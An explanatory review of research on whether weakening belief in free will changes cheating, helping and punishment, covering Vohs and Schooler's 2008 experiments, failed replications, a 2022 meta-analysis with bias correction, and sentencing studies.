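# How changed metaphysical beliefs affect moral behavior: the empirical evidence

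## The question and how it can be tested

A metaphysical belief is a belief about what fundamentally exists or how reality works. Examples include beliefs about whether people have free will, whether a single self lasts through a person's life, whether there is a god, and whether some acts are wrong no matter what anyone thinks. Philosophers and religious writers have long argued that such beliefs influence moral behavior, meaning actions that affect others or break shared norms, such as cheating, helping, giving, and punishing. If they are right, a person who changes their mind about God or free will should eventually act differently too.

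Psychology experiments on free will go back to 2008, when Vohs and Schooler found that students cheated more after reading a passage arguing against it. Researchers have since studied moral truth, the self, meditation, psychedelic drugs and the loss of religious faith. This evidence may soon have another use, because AI systems may start telling people unwelcome things about their own minds and motives.

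### Two predictions about free will

Most of the philosophers in this dispute doubt that people have libertarian free will, the power to make choices that earlier causes do not determine. They disagree about what would happen if everyone came to share that doubt.

Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, thinks that society needs belief in free will whether or not it is true. In *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality Of Illusion* (2012), he wrote that widespread disbelief would be "dire and destructive". In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble* (2024), he argued that someone tempted to steal can foresee the excuse that nobody is ever to blame. If everyone accepts that excuse, the thief can expect neither deserved blame from others nor guilt of his own, so he has less reason to resist. Smilansky adds that children who grow up without blame are unlikely to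 form dependable habits of responsible conduct. He also thinks gratitude would weaken, because people could be glad that a mother raised her children through decades of poverty but could not give her credit for it. He relies on what seems psychologically likely rather than on experiments, and on the fact that no known society has tried to live this way. That fact is a fair reason for caution, but it also means that nobody has observed the outcome he fears.

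Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso expect nearly the reverse. They reject "basic desert", the idea that a person deserves blame or praise just for having done the act, whatever good or harm the blame or praise would do. In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, they argue that people who gave up this idea could still call an act bad, ask the offender for reasons, demand an apology and detain the dangerous, but would lose a kind of moral anger that often wrecks relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists moral concern, disappointment, sorrow and resolve as Pereboom's substitutes for this anger. In a 2026 book, *How to Live Well without Free Will*, Caruso still holds that disbelief in free will makes room for compassion.

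In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, the psychologists Greene and Cohen (2004) applied the hopeful prediction to criminal law. They forecast that brain science would make the causes of crime so vivid that people would stop seeing criminals as deserving to suffer. Support for retributive punishment, which people impose because the wrongdoer deserves it and not to prevent further harm, would then decline. They suggested that disbelief in free will might matter little in daily life but a great deal when a legislature writes a penal code, just as the curvature of space matters to a rocket engineer but not to a grocery shopper.

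These predictions conflict less than they seem to. Smilansky's is about how people handle their own temptations, and Greene and Cohen's is about how they respond to other people's crimes, so someone who stops believing in free will could both cheat more and punish less. Both predictions depend on the assumption that the belief affects conduct, which experiments can test. Some policy depends on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "illusionism", Smilansky's view that those who know the truth should leave other people's belief alone, with "disillusionism", the view that scholars should correct it.

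Similar disputes arise over other beliefs. Many people once warned that disbelief in God would destroy public morals. Caruso argues in *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications* that this warning proved wrong, which is a reason to discount the similar warning about disbelief in free will. People who give up moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what any person or culture thinks, might feel less bound by those claims or become more tolerant of people who reject them. Someone who concludes that no single self persists through life might become less selfish, but might also feel less bound by past promises, seeing them as made by someone else.

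### From an argument to an act

To test any of these predictions a researcher has to follow a chain of causes:

intervention → metaphysical belief → moral behavior

The intervention may be an essay, a university course, a retreat, a drug or a break with a church. In research on free will, experimenters usually use an anti-free-will manipulation, which is a text, video or set of statements intended to weaken people's belief in free will. A change in behavior or attitude that results from the change in belief is called a downstream effect.

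An intervention can fail to change the belief it targets. Caruso describes work by Nadelhoffer and Wright, who designed three texts to shift people's views on free will, all of which failed. If cheating doesn't change after people read such a text, researchers can't conclude anything about the effect of disbelief, because the text didn't change what people believed.

A changed belief may also fail to change behavior. A reader may sincerely conclude that free will is an illusion and still hand in a lost wallet, out of habit or sympathy, or because her views on honesty never depended on her views about free will. Greene and Cohen's shopper similarly holds the belief but does not use it.

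A harder problem is that a passage may change behavior, but not by changing the belief it was meant to change. Several experimenters have used a passage by the Nobel Prize-winning scientist Francis Crick. Caruso notes that besides denying free will, it argues against the soul and could leave readers thinking that their choices have no effect on anything, which is a bleaker claim than most philosophical skeptics make. He also suggests that reading an eminent scientist's dismissal of something they cherish may weaken people's self-control. The theory of self-control behind this suggestion has had its own trouble with replication, but he proposes a good test that does not depend on it. People with strong pro-American beliefs would read long quotations from Noam Chomsky against those beliefs, and experimenters would see whether they cheat more. If they do, that would suggest that the Crick passage's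 effect does not come from weakened belief in free will.

Outside the laboratory, even more things besides a changed belief can explain a change in behavior. A woman on a meditation retreat may come to doubt that she has a lasting self, but she also drinks no alcohol for ten days, hears talks praising kindness and lives among people who chose to be there. A psychedelic drug alters mood and perception for hours, often with a therapist in the room, and most people who take one can tell that they did not get the placebo. Someone who leaves a church loses weekly company and regular requests to donate and volunteer, perhaps in the same year as a divorce or a move to another city. The change in behavior may even cause the change in belief, since someone who has begun to break a church's rules has a motive to stop believing in them.

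Researchers can partly separate the effect of a changed belief from the other effects of an intervention in two ways. They can compare the intervention with one that is identical except for the doctrine, such as the same breathing exercises without any teaching about the self. They can also test whether the people whose beliefs changed most also changed their behavior most. The first method is better, because people whose beliefs change easily may differ from the rest in other ways.

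### Four research designs

In a *randomized experiment*, the researcher randomly assigns people to different groups. For example, half might read an essay against free will and half an essay about something neutral. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a reliable difference between them afterwards must come from the essay. But the essay may change more than the belief, and any of those changes could cause the difference. Experiments on free will also tend to be short. Participants answer questions or face a temptation within the hour, whereas Smilansky and Caruso are arguing about lifetimes and whole societies. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to lose their faith.

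In a *before-and-after survey*, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after an event, such as a retreat or a drug session. Without a comparison group, they can show that people changed but not why. People may have changed over that time anyway, and they often sign up for such events at a low point, from which many would have recovered regardless.

A *panel study* also returns to the same people, but over years, and it usually includes many to whom nothing much happened. Researchers can then see whether belief faded before or after giving fell. They can also compare each person with their earlier self, which removes the influence of fixed traits like upbringing. Events that affect both belief and conduct, as a divorce may, can still distort the comparison.

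In a *natural experiment*, an outside event sorts people into groups, rather than the researcher. For example, a retreat center with too few beds might draw lots among its applicants. Or a new law might keep children born after a certain date in school for an extra year, and some of them might lose their religion as a result. If the sorting was unrelated to people's character, a difference between the groups comes from the event. This may be as close as anyone gets to an experiment on religious belief. However, the extra year of school will have changed more than religion, so the loss of religion may not explain the difference.

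All four are stronger than a comparison between places, which arguments in this debate still rely on heavily. Caruso supports his analogy with belief in God partly by pointing out that murder and violent crime are more common in highly religious countries than in secular ones, and that American states show the same pattern. This counts against the prediction that unbelief leads to chaos. But countries also differ in wealth, policing and other ways, and the least religious residents of a violent, religious state may be committing most of its crime.

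### Reading the numbers

Studies of cheating, donations and prison terms use different units, so researchers convert their results into a *standardized effect size*, written $d$ or $g$. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Suppose people who read one essay take \$5 too much on average, people who read another take \$4 too much, and the standard deviation, or typical spread, within each group is \$2. Then $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. ($g$ is $d$ with a small correction for small samples.) By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups mostly overlap, and a person picked at random from the first group would take more than one from the second about 64 percent of the time.

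Effects also shrink at each step from essay to belief to behavior. Suppose an essay lowers belief in free will by 0.3 standard deviations, and a drop of one standard deviation in belief raises cheating by 0.2 standard deviations. If the essay works only through the belief, it raises cheating by 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. With a hundred in each group, finding no effect is almost no evidence that the belief doesn't influence cheating.

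A *manipulation check* measures whether the experiment changed the belief it was meant to change. After the essay, for example, participants rate their agreement with "People have complete control over the decisions they make." If both groups give the same ratings, the essay failed to change the belief. Different ratings are only partial evidence that it succeeded, because they may reflect *demand effects*, which arise when participants guess what the researcher expects and answer accordingly. A student who has just read three pages against free will and is then asked about it can guess the purpose of the experiment, and may tick "disagree" to be helpful.

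*Small-study bias* inflates a pooled result when small studies are published mainly if they find large effects. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to pass the usual test of statistical significance, compared with about 0.12 with 500 per group. If journals print only significant results, every published study with 20 people per group will report an effect of at least about 0.64, even if the true effect is zero. An average of such studies will also be too large, and adding more of them does not correct the error.

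One defense is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data. A team might commit to counting how many puzzles people falsely claim to have solved, and to dropping only participants who quit early. If that count shows no effect, the team cannot quietly switch to another measure that does.

### Better, worse and unstable

Behavior is easy to confuse with stated intentions and moral judgments. A *stated intention* is what people say they would do, such as "I would give the extra change back." A *moral judgment* is what they think of an act, or what they think someone should do about it, such as "He deserves ten years." People give up nothing by stating either one. Webb and Sheeran's 2006 review of experiments on behavior change found that interventions changed behavior only about half as much as they changed intentions. Much of the evidence on punishment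 consists of ordinary people recommending sentences for invented criminals. These recommendations are moral judgments, whereas a judge's sentence in court is behavior because it sends a real person to prison.

Nearly every moral outlook favors less cheating and more helping, so Smilansky and Caruso would agree on whether a change in either was an improvement, but they would disagree about punishment. Caruso sees a weaker desire for retribution as progress. People who believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment think it is unjust for a murderer to get off lightly, and Smilansky regards the rule that only the guilty should suffer, each according to his own choices, as perhaps humanity's greatest moral achievement. He fears that officials who think only about future benefits would gradually lower the standard of proof.

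Less retribution may not mean milder punishment. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, a 2026 study of Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, points out that someone who punishes because offenders deserve it has a reason to stop once the penalty fits the crime, while someone who wants to prevent harm may favor locking a dangerous person up indefinitely. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* (2019) cites legal scholars who deny that sentences become milder when they are no longer justified by desert. Others have worried that biological explanations lead to harsher punishment by making an offender look permanently dangerous, although *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* notes that studies of psychopathic and schizophrenic offenders had not found this. Less retributive feeling, milder punishment and greater justice are therefore separate findings, and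 showing that justice has increased requires a moral argument as well as data.

Values are unstable if they shift widely, reverse, or stop guiding choices after a change of belief. One example is what AI researchers call an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goals refer to things that are missing from its new picture of the world. Averages can hide this instability. If half the readers of an essay give \$20 more to charity than they otherwise would and the other half give \$20 less, $d$ is zero and the essay appears to have no effect. To detect the change, researchers have to compare the spread of donations as well as the average between readers and a control group, ask the same people the same questions some weeks later, and check whether their stated values still predict their behavior.

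## Arguments against free will and their effect on cheating and helping

Smilansky feared that people would behave worse if they stopped believing in free will. The first experimental support came in 2008, when *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler) reported two experiments on cheating. By 2020 other academics had cited the paper about 850 times, and *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* had mentioned it. Most of what psychologists have since learned about belief in free will and everyday honesty comes from attempts to repeat or extend those experiments.

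### The original experiments

In the first experiment, 30 undergraduates came to the laboratory one at a time, and each read one of two randomly assigned passages from Francis Crick's book *The Astonishing Hypothesis*. In one, Crick argues that free will is an illusion and says that most scientists now agree. The other is about consciousness and does not mention free will. The students then filled in questionnaires about their belief in free will and their mood.

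Next the students did 20 long sums in their heads, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. The experimenter explained that, because of a programming glitch, the computer would show the answer to each sum while they were still working on it, unless they pressed the space bar. She said that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but asked them to solve the problems honestly. In fact the computer recorded how often they pressed it. Students who had read Crick's argument against free will let the answer appear on 14.0 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 9.7 for the others.

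Vohs and Schooler did not publish effect sizes. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues calculated them from the printed figures as $d$ = 0.88 for cheating and 1.20 for the fall in belief, both large. However, with 15 students per group, the printed averages and standard deviations for cheating imply a test statistic $t$ (the difference between groups divided by its standard error) of about 2.4, while Vohs and Schooler reported 3.04. Both values pass the usual threshold for significance, but 2.4 is noticeably weaker evidence.

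A student in this experiment could also "cheat" by doing nothing, so the passage may have made people listless rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler saw this problem and designed their second experiment so that cheating required an action.

This time they recruited 122 undergraduates and had to drop three. Some of the students read 15 statements against free will and thought about each for a minute. One statement began, "Ultimately, we are biological computers". Others read statements in favor of free will, or neutral facts about topics like sugar cane. All of them were then offered $1 for each correct answer on 15 practice problems for the Graduate Record Examination, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The experimenter then looked at her phone and said she had forgotten a meeting. She told the students to mark their own answers, take what they had earned from an envelope of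 $1 coins, and shred their answer sheets.

Two more groups had no chance to cheat, because the experimenter marked their tests. One of them had read the statements against free will, which allowed Vohs and Schooler to confirm that the statements didn't make people better at the problems. The students who had read those statements and paid themselves took more money than the other four groups ($d$ = 0.84 by Nadelhoffer and colleagues' calculation). Reading statements in favor of free will didn't change how much people took.

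The shredder made the students anonymous, so Vohs and Schooler never knew how many coins each one took. They divided the number of coins missing from a room by the two to five people in it, so one greedy student could have raised the average for everyone in the room.

The published analysis counts each of 119 students as a separate data point, although students in the same room shared a single average and so were not independent. In a version of the paper on Vohs's university website, Vohs and Schooler give corrected figures that fit an analysis with 72 data points, about the number one would get by counting each room once. The $t$ statistic comparing the anti-free-will group with the rest drops from 4.48 to 2.68, and the overall test for differences among the five groups is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold ($p$ = 0.068). The effect size, estimated with the standard shortcut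 $d = 2t/\sqrt{df}$, falls from 0.84 to about 0.65.

In both experiments, students who expressed less belief in free will cheated more, with correlations of −0.53 and −0.47. When Vohs and Schooler controlled for belief, the text a student had read no longer significantly predicted cheating, and they concluded that the change in belief had caused the cheating. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students reported their beliefs minutes after reading the text. A student who was especially impressed by the text, or especially keen to go along with it, might have both rejected free will and cheated, without the change in belief causing the cheating.

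Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall extended the idea to helping and aggression in 2009. In one experiment, people who had read statements against free will were less willing to help in imagined situations. In another, people who had read such statements served more hot sauce to a stranger who disliked spicy food, a common laboratory measure of aggression. The helping experiment measured stated intentions, so only the hot sauce experiment measured behavior, and that behavior was rather unusual.

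### Attempts to repeat the cheating result

Zwaan (2013), a psychologist, repeated the arithmetic experiment online with 152 Americans and blogged about it. The Crick passage changed neither their belief in free will nor their cheating. The original experiment dated from 2003, and when Zwaan's graduate student wrote to Vohs for details, she no longer remembered everything about it, according to Zwaan, but did remember who the students were. *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating* (2013), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes Zwaan's account that they attended the University of Utah and that about half were active in the Mormon Church, for which free will is an important doctrine.

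Arguments against free will may unsettle devout Mormons more than they do the average American online, which would reconcile the two results. But this is a guess made after the fact, and an effect limited to people with a religious stake in free will would not justify warnings about the general public.

The next attempt was part of the Open Science Collaboration, in which psychologists repeated 100 published studies to see how many of the results would replicate. Vohs and Schooler's study was the most cited of the 100. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the arithmetic experiment and, as Nadelhoffer and colleagues report, again found no change in belief and no link between weaker belief and cheating.

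A replication can fail because it was done poorly. Crick's prose is hard to read, and the questionnaire in the 2015 attempt was not very reliable. To test whether these problems explained the failure, Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, ran two versions side by side with 621 participants. One followed the 2015 materials closely, and the other used an easier text against free will and a better questionnaire. The improvements made no difference to the outcome. Across both versions, the groups differed by $d$ = 0.064 in belief and $d$ = 0.076 in cheating, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for cheating, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, had an upper limit of 0.22, a quarter of the original 0.88.

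Buttrick and colleagues' result is strong evidence that reading the Crick passage does not have a large effect on cheating. But it provides almost no evidence about the effect of disbelief in free will, because the passage did not reduce participants' belief. In an exploratory analysis, which is more relevant to that question, participants who expressed less belief in free will, for whatever reason, were no more likely to cheat.

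Testing the effects of disbelief in free will requires changing people's beliefs first. Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried to do this in five studies of Americans recruited online, four of them preregistered. Three of the studies included a chance to cheat. Participants took a 15-item "intelligence test" on paper at home, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores, which nobody could check. They knew that the ten best scorers would each get $10. If disbelief in free will encourages cheating, the group that read arguments against free will should have reported higher scores.

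| Study | Participants | What the anti-free-will group read | Difference in belief in free will ($d$) | Average score claimed (anti-free-will group / control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 15 statements, 30 seconds each | +0.23, not significant | no test |
| 2 | 283 | Crick passage | −0.01, not significant | 9.5 / 10.3 |
| 3 | 268 | Crick passage | −0.17, not significant | 9.8 / 10.1 |
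| 4 | 804 | 15 statements, one minute each | −0.13 | no test |
| 5 | 982 | 15 statements, one minute each | −0.15 | 9.9 / 10.1 |

Nadelhoffer and colleagues changed the design after each failure in ways that made the original finding more likely to recur. They worried that answering questions about free will before the test might have made the effect of the Crick passage wear off, so in the third study they moved those questions to the end. For the fourth, they doubled the reading time per statement and roughly tripled the sample. In the second and third studies, they also told participants that the session consisted of two unrelated studies. Vohs and Schooler had done this too but left it out of their paper, though they said privately that it seemed to matter.

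With about 400 people in each group, reading against free will finally weakened belief in it, by about a tenth as much as in the original study. The effect was larger on a simpler measure, a slider from 0 to 100 for agreement with "I have free will". In the fourth study, those who had read against free will scored 73 and the others 83. But cheating did not increase in any study that tested for it. The people who had read against free will claimed slightly lower scores each time, and none of these differences was significant.

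These participants read at home, probably with less attention than students in a quiet laboratory, although Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check. They argued that most people encounter arguments against free will on their own computers, so a home setting is closer to the situation that worried Vohs and Schooler. Schooler and Vohs have since acknowledged that the link between belief in free will and moral behavior is harder to determine than they first assumed.

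### People who already doubt free will

If disbelief in free will weakens moral restraint, people who already doubt free will before any experiment should cheat more and give less than believers do. Baumeister and colleagues found a sizable link of this kind in 2009, a standardized association of 0.30 between belief in free will and helping.

Crone and Levy (2018) set out to explain this link in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People*, but could not reproduce it. Their four studies included 921 Americans. In the first, each person got a bonus of 10 cents and could give some of it to the Red Cross. Almost half gave nothing, so in the later studies people made a series of choices about how to split money between themselves and a charity they chose. In two of those studies, one randomly selected participant's choices were carried out with real money, with up to $128.50 at stake.

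To measure cheating, Crone and Levy asked people in the last three studies to roll a die in private and remember the number. People then learned which numbers paid best and reported what they had rolled. This method can't detect individual lies, but honest people would report each number about equally often, so if one kind of person reports the best-paying numbers more often than chance predicts, some of them are lying.

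People who believed in free will were no more generous; the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.06. They were also no more honest when reporting a die roll. The correlation between belief and cheating was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.04. A single die roll is a crude measure of cheating because the result is mostly luck, but it was sensitive enough to show a correlation of −0.16 between cheating and moral identity, which is how central traits like fairness and kindness are to a person's view of themselves. Belief in free will appears to matter less for cheating than moral identity does, if it matters at all.

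People who believed that humans have a nonphysical essence did cheat somewhat less (−0.13), although this could be chance because Crone and Levy ran many comparisons. But texts against free will also weaken belief in a nonphysical mind, and Crick's argues directly against the soul. If people cheated more after reading such a text, an experimenter could not be sure that their beliefs about free will played any part.

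A survey of this kind can't show how someone would behave after losing their belief in free will. Someone who has doubted free will for 20 years has had more time than a recent convert to find other reasons to be honest. But Crone and Levy's results are direct evidence against Vohs's claim, made to a journalist, that people who naturally believe less in free will show the same effects as people in the laboratory.

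### Pooling the experiments

In 2022 a team that included Schooler published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of all the experiments they could find in which researchers tried to change people's belief in free will. They found 145, and including the 95 that were unpublished reduces the risk of small-study bias.

They first found that the manipulations change what people report believing. Belief in free will fell by $g$ = 0.29, and belief in determinism, the idea that earlier causes fix everything that happens, rose by 0.17. The fall in free will belief was larger in published experiments (0.51) than in unpublished ones (0.23), but was still clear in the unpublished ones alone. It was also smaller when researchers asked about belief at the end of the session (0.21) than right after the text (0.38).

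For behavior, the team pooled 23 experiments on what they loosely called antisocial behavior. The category includes cheating and refusing to help, but also prejudice and blaming victims, which are attitudes. Manipulations against free will raised antisocial behavior by $g$ = 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.55. This is weak support for Vohs and Schooler, because the large effects came mostly from small experiments and the larger experiments tended to find no effect.

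To correct for small-study bias, the team fitted a line through the results:

$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \times SE_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the effect that experiment $i$ found, and $SE_i$ is its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, which is smaller in larger experiments. The slope $b_1$ is zero if small and large experiments find the same effect on average, and positive if small experiments are pooled mainly when they find a large effect. The intercept $b_0$ is the corrected estimate, the effect one would expect from an experiment so large that it had no chance error.

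For antisocial behavior, the slope relating effect size to standard error was 3.01. The standard error is about 0.32 for an experiment with 20 people per group and about 0.10 for one with 200 per group. At this slope, the predicted effect is about 0.65 larger in the smaller experiment, even if both tested the same effect. The corrected estimate was 0.00. A variant of the method that uses the squared standard error, which usually corrects less when a real effect exists, also gave 0.00.

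That figure is approximate. These corrections can overshoot and turn a positive effect into a negative one, and the team recorded any such result as zero. Small experiments may also produce effects that really are larger, since a researcher who supervises 20 students in person may get them to read more carefully than 500 strangers online would. The unpublished experiments provide a check that does not depend on the line. Their average effect was 0.15, not distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.50 for the published ones.

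Only eight experiments measured cheating. Their pooled effect was not significant ($g$ = 0.39, confidence interval −0.12 to 0.91), and the true effect could be zero or very large. Correction also reduced this estimate to 0.00, but the correction is unreliable with so few experiments. Among the experiments that succeeded in changing belief, the effect on cheating was 0.94, but three of the four results behind that figure came from Vohs and Schooler's paper.

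The team also looked at the $p$-values of 49 significant results, this time on any outcome, from gratitude to conformity. If significant results reflect real effects, very small $p$-values such as 0.001 should be much more common than values just under 0.05. Here the distribution was almost flat. The formal test still found some evidence that at least one effect was real, but not after the team removed the single most significant result. A separate test did not show that real effects were absent either. The team concluded that they had found no clear evidence that texts against free will change behavior, but had not shown that such texts have no effect.

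### How large an experiment would have to be

Redoing the earlier calculation with the average from the meta-analysis shows why the question is still open. If a text lowers belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations, and a fall of one full standard deviation in belief again changes conduct by an assumed 0.2, the text should change conduct by

$$0.29 \times 0.2 = 0.058$$

standard deviations. For an experiment with two equal groups, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed in each group is

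$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.058^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. That makes about 9,400 people in all. Nadelhoffer and colleagues' largest experiment had 982, and with that many people the chance of detecting an effect of 0.058 is only about 15 percent.

This calculation assumes that the text affects conduct only through belief, that each further loss of belief matters as much as the last, and that the 0.29 reflects a real change of mind rather than politeness toward the experimenter. The 0.2 is also an assumption, since nobody has measured it. It is meant to be modest but not trivial, though Crone and Levy's survey suggests that it may be too high, at least for cheating.

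The 0.29 is also somewhat high because many of the experiments behind it compared a text against free will with a text in favor of it, which widens the gap between the groups. In comparisons with a neutral text, belief fell by only 0.18. This lowers the expected effect on conduct to 0.036 and raises the number of people needed to about 12,000 per group.

A null result in this field can be good evidence against a large effect but nearly useless as evidence against a smaller one, as Nadelhoffer and colleagues' fifth study shows. They called it compelling evidence that people can lose some belief in free will without cheating more. The statements lowered belief by 0.15 standard deviations, and the confidence interval for their effect on claimed scores runs from about −0.19 to 0.06 standard deviations. If the statements worked only through belief, a full standard deviation of disbelief could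 add at most about 0.06 / 0.15, or 0.4, standard deviations to cheating. In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, the corresponding figure was 0.88 / 1.20, or 0.73. The fifth study is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect as strong as the original one, but it is compatible with an effect of 0.2.

An effect of 0.058 would not matter much in the laboratory, since it amounts to a fifth of one extra question falsely claimed on Nadelhoffer and colleagues' test. Whether it would matter outside the laboratory depends on things these experiments did not test, such as whether the effect would add up over years and whether a whole society would respond like an individual who has read 15 sentences. The failed replications remove the apparent laboratory support for Smilansky's warning, but they don't refute it.

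### Whether the texts change minds at all

All of this assumes that people who report less belief in free will after reading a text have actually changed their minds. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, tested that assumption in a registered report, where a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data and commits to publishing whatever they find. Two of the three had also worked on the meta-analysis.

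In the first two experiments, people who read a text against free will reported weaker belief in free will than people who read a control text, both on the same day and the next day. In the second experiment, the difference remained after a week. But participants could tell that the later questions were connected to the text, so demand effects, rather than a lasting change of mind, could explain the difference even after a week.

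In the third experiment, Genschow and colleagues kept participants from connecting the questionnaire with the earlier session, and the effect over time disappeared.

The simplest explanation is that participants in the first two experiments had not changed their minds and were answering as they thought the researchers expected (a demand effect). The text may instead have persuaded them, but the new view came to mind only when something reminded them of it. Either way, a belief that people express only when reminded of it is unlikely to guide them when they find a wallet in the street. This pattern also weakens the case for treating the 0.29 in the meta-analysis as a change in belief. If much of it is a demand effect, the real change in belief and the expected effect on behavior are both smaller, and even 4,700 people per group would be too few to detect that effect.

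This is fairly reassuring for anyone wondering whether scientists should keep quiet about free will, because one article or popular lecture probably leaves most people's beliefs unchanged. It is less helpful for learning what sincere disbelief does, because it suggests that psychologists have hardly ever produced any.

In the same month, *Free will and trolley dilemmas* (Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo, 2026) reported a positive result from three experiments at a Venezuelan university, each with 88 students. Half the students read a simplified Spanish version of Crick's argument, and the other half read about the structure of the brain. They had 25 minutes to read and 20 to write a summary, which is far more engagement than most experiments require. In the meta-analysis, belief in free will fell about twice as far when people had to summarize or rewrite the material immediately (0.46) as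 when they only read or watched it (0.22). Five minutes after writing the summary, each student answered yes or no to one moral dilemma.

In the first experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the student can pull a lever to send it down a side track where it will kill one. Of the 44 students who had read Crick, 33 would pull the lever, compared with 41 of the 44 in the control group ($p$ = 0.0385). In the second experiment, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Seven of the students who had read Crick would push him, as would nine in the control group. In the third, a child is drowning in a pond, and saving the child will ruin the student's expensive shoes. All 44 students in the control group would go in, compared with 38 of the 44 who had read Crick ($p$ = 0.0261).

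Andrade and colleagues suggest that reading about determinism causes "moral inertia", in which people feel less that they cause events and are more inclined to let them run their course, but are no more willing to do harm. This fits the old suspicion that Vohs and Schooler's arithmetic task measured passivity rather than dishonesty.

The evidence for it is weak, however. The drowning-child result depends on six students. If one of them had answered differently, $p$ would have been about 0.055 and the result would no longer have been significant. A common correction for chance findings across three experiments is to divide the significance threshold by three, to about 0.017, and neither result meets that threshold. The answers are also stated intentions about imaginary emergencies, in which the students had nothing to lose. Andrade and colleagues did not ask about belief in free will after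 the reading, so we can't tell whether it had changed.

Three experiments with 44 people per group do not outweigh the larger null results on actual cheating, or the registered report's evidence that the measured change in belief may be partly an artifact. They also do not flatly contradict those findings, because they measured a different outcome and used a more intensive reading task. The closest thing to a direct test of moral inertia with real behavior is Buttrick and colleagues' replication, in which participants had to press the space bar to keep the answer off the screen. If Crick's argument makes people passive, those who read it should have pressed the bar less often, but no such difference was detectable among the 621 participants.

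## Disbelief in free will, blame and forgiveness

The cheating experiments left Greene and Cohen's prediction about punishment untested. That prediction applies to only one of the reasons for punishing.

A retributivist thinks a murderer should suffer because he freely chose to kill. If he could not have chosen otherwise, that reason disappears. A consequentialist punishes for the good it does, such as deterring other people or keeping a dangerous man off the streets. That reason still holds without free will, because the threat of prison can be one of the causes of people's choices. So someone who stops believing in free will has a reason to give up retribution but not deterrence.

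Some legal theorists reject the first half of this argument. Morse and Moore hold that an offender who was capable of choosing can deserve punishment for his choice, whatever caused it. Someone who agrees with them could stop believing in libertarian free will and still support retribution as strongly as before.

### Four studies of sentencing

*Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) began with an online survey of 244 Americans, who read descriptions of retributive and consequentialist motives for criminal punishment and rated how much each should count. People who believed more strongly in free will tended to support retribution more (a standardized coefficient of 0.24), but belief in free will was unrelated to support for consequentialist punishment (−0.02). After controlling for politics, religion and demographics, the coefficient for retribution fell to 0.16,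 about half the size of the one linking retribution to social conservatism.

In the second study, 46 students read either Crick's argument against free will or a neutral passage from the same book, then acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. He would first undergo two years of treatment that was almost certain to stop him from offending again, and both lawyers agreed that holding him longer would not deter anyone else. For a student who accepted this, retribution was the only reason left for more prison time. The students chose from seven options, from no prison after the treatment (1) to life without parole (7). Those who had read Crick's argument averaged 2.91 and the others 3.96, a large difference ($d$ = 0.82) that corresponds to about five years instead of ten.

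In the third study, 88 students read popular science articles, either about brain scans and conscious intention or about nuclear power and headache remedies. None of the articles mentioned free will. Students who had read about the brain recommended shorter sentences for the same offender ($d$ = 0.45) and thought him less blameworthy ($d$ = 0.52). Their belief in free will was only marginally lower ($p$ = 0.07).

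The survey gives a reason to doubt the size of these effects. In a separate sample, the Crick passage lowered belief in free will by about 0.36 standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistic. If each standard deviation of belief changes support for retribution by 0.24, the passage should shorten sentences by

$$0.36 \times 0.24 \approx 0.09$$

standard deviations. The second study found an effect nine times as large. Either the passage made students more lenient in some way that had little to do with free will, or the small sample exaggerated the effect.

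The fourth study followed 34 students in an introductory neuroscience class and 34 in a geography class at a university. On the first and last days of term, ten weeks apart, they sentenced the offender in a shortened version of the story. The neuroscience students' average fell from 3.41 to 2.91, which was significant ($p$ = 0.04), and the geography students' average fell from 3.32 to 3.08, which was not. But to show that the neuroscience course made a difference, its students had to change more than the geography students, and the difference between the two changes was far from significant ($p$ = 0.64). The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Minimizing Belief in Free Will May Lessen Support for Criminal Punishment*, reported a decrease in one class and "no change" in the other, but omitted the comparison between them.

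The neuroscience students who felt they had learned most about the brain reduced their sentences most ($r$ = −0.45), and the geography class showed no such pattern, which suggests that the course may have mattered. Grades did not predict the change in either class. But Shariff and colleagues did not measure these students' belief in free will, so even a clear effect of the course would not have shown that disbelief was responsible. A neuroscience course may also teach students about brain injury and addiction, which could make them more sympathetic to offenders or more hopeful about treatment. Students may also pick up attitudes from their lecturer and classmates over the ten weeks.

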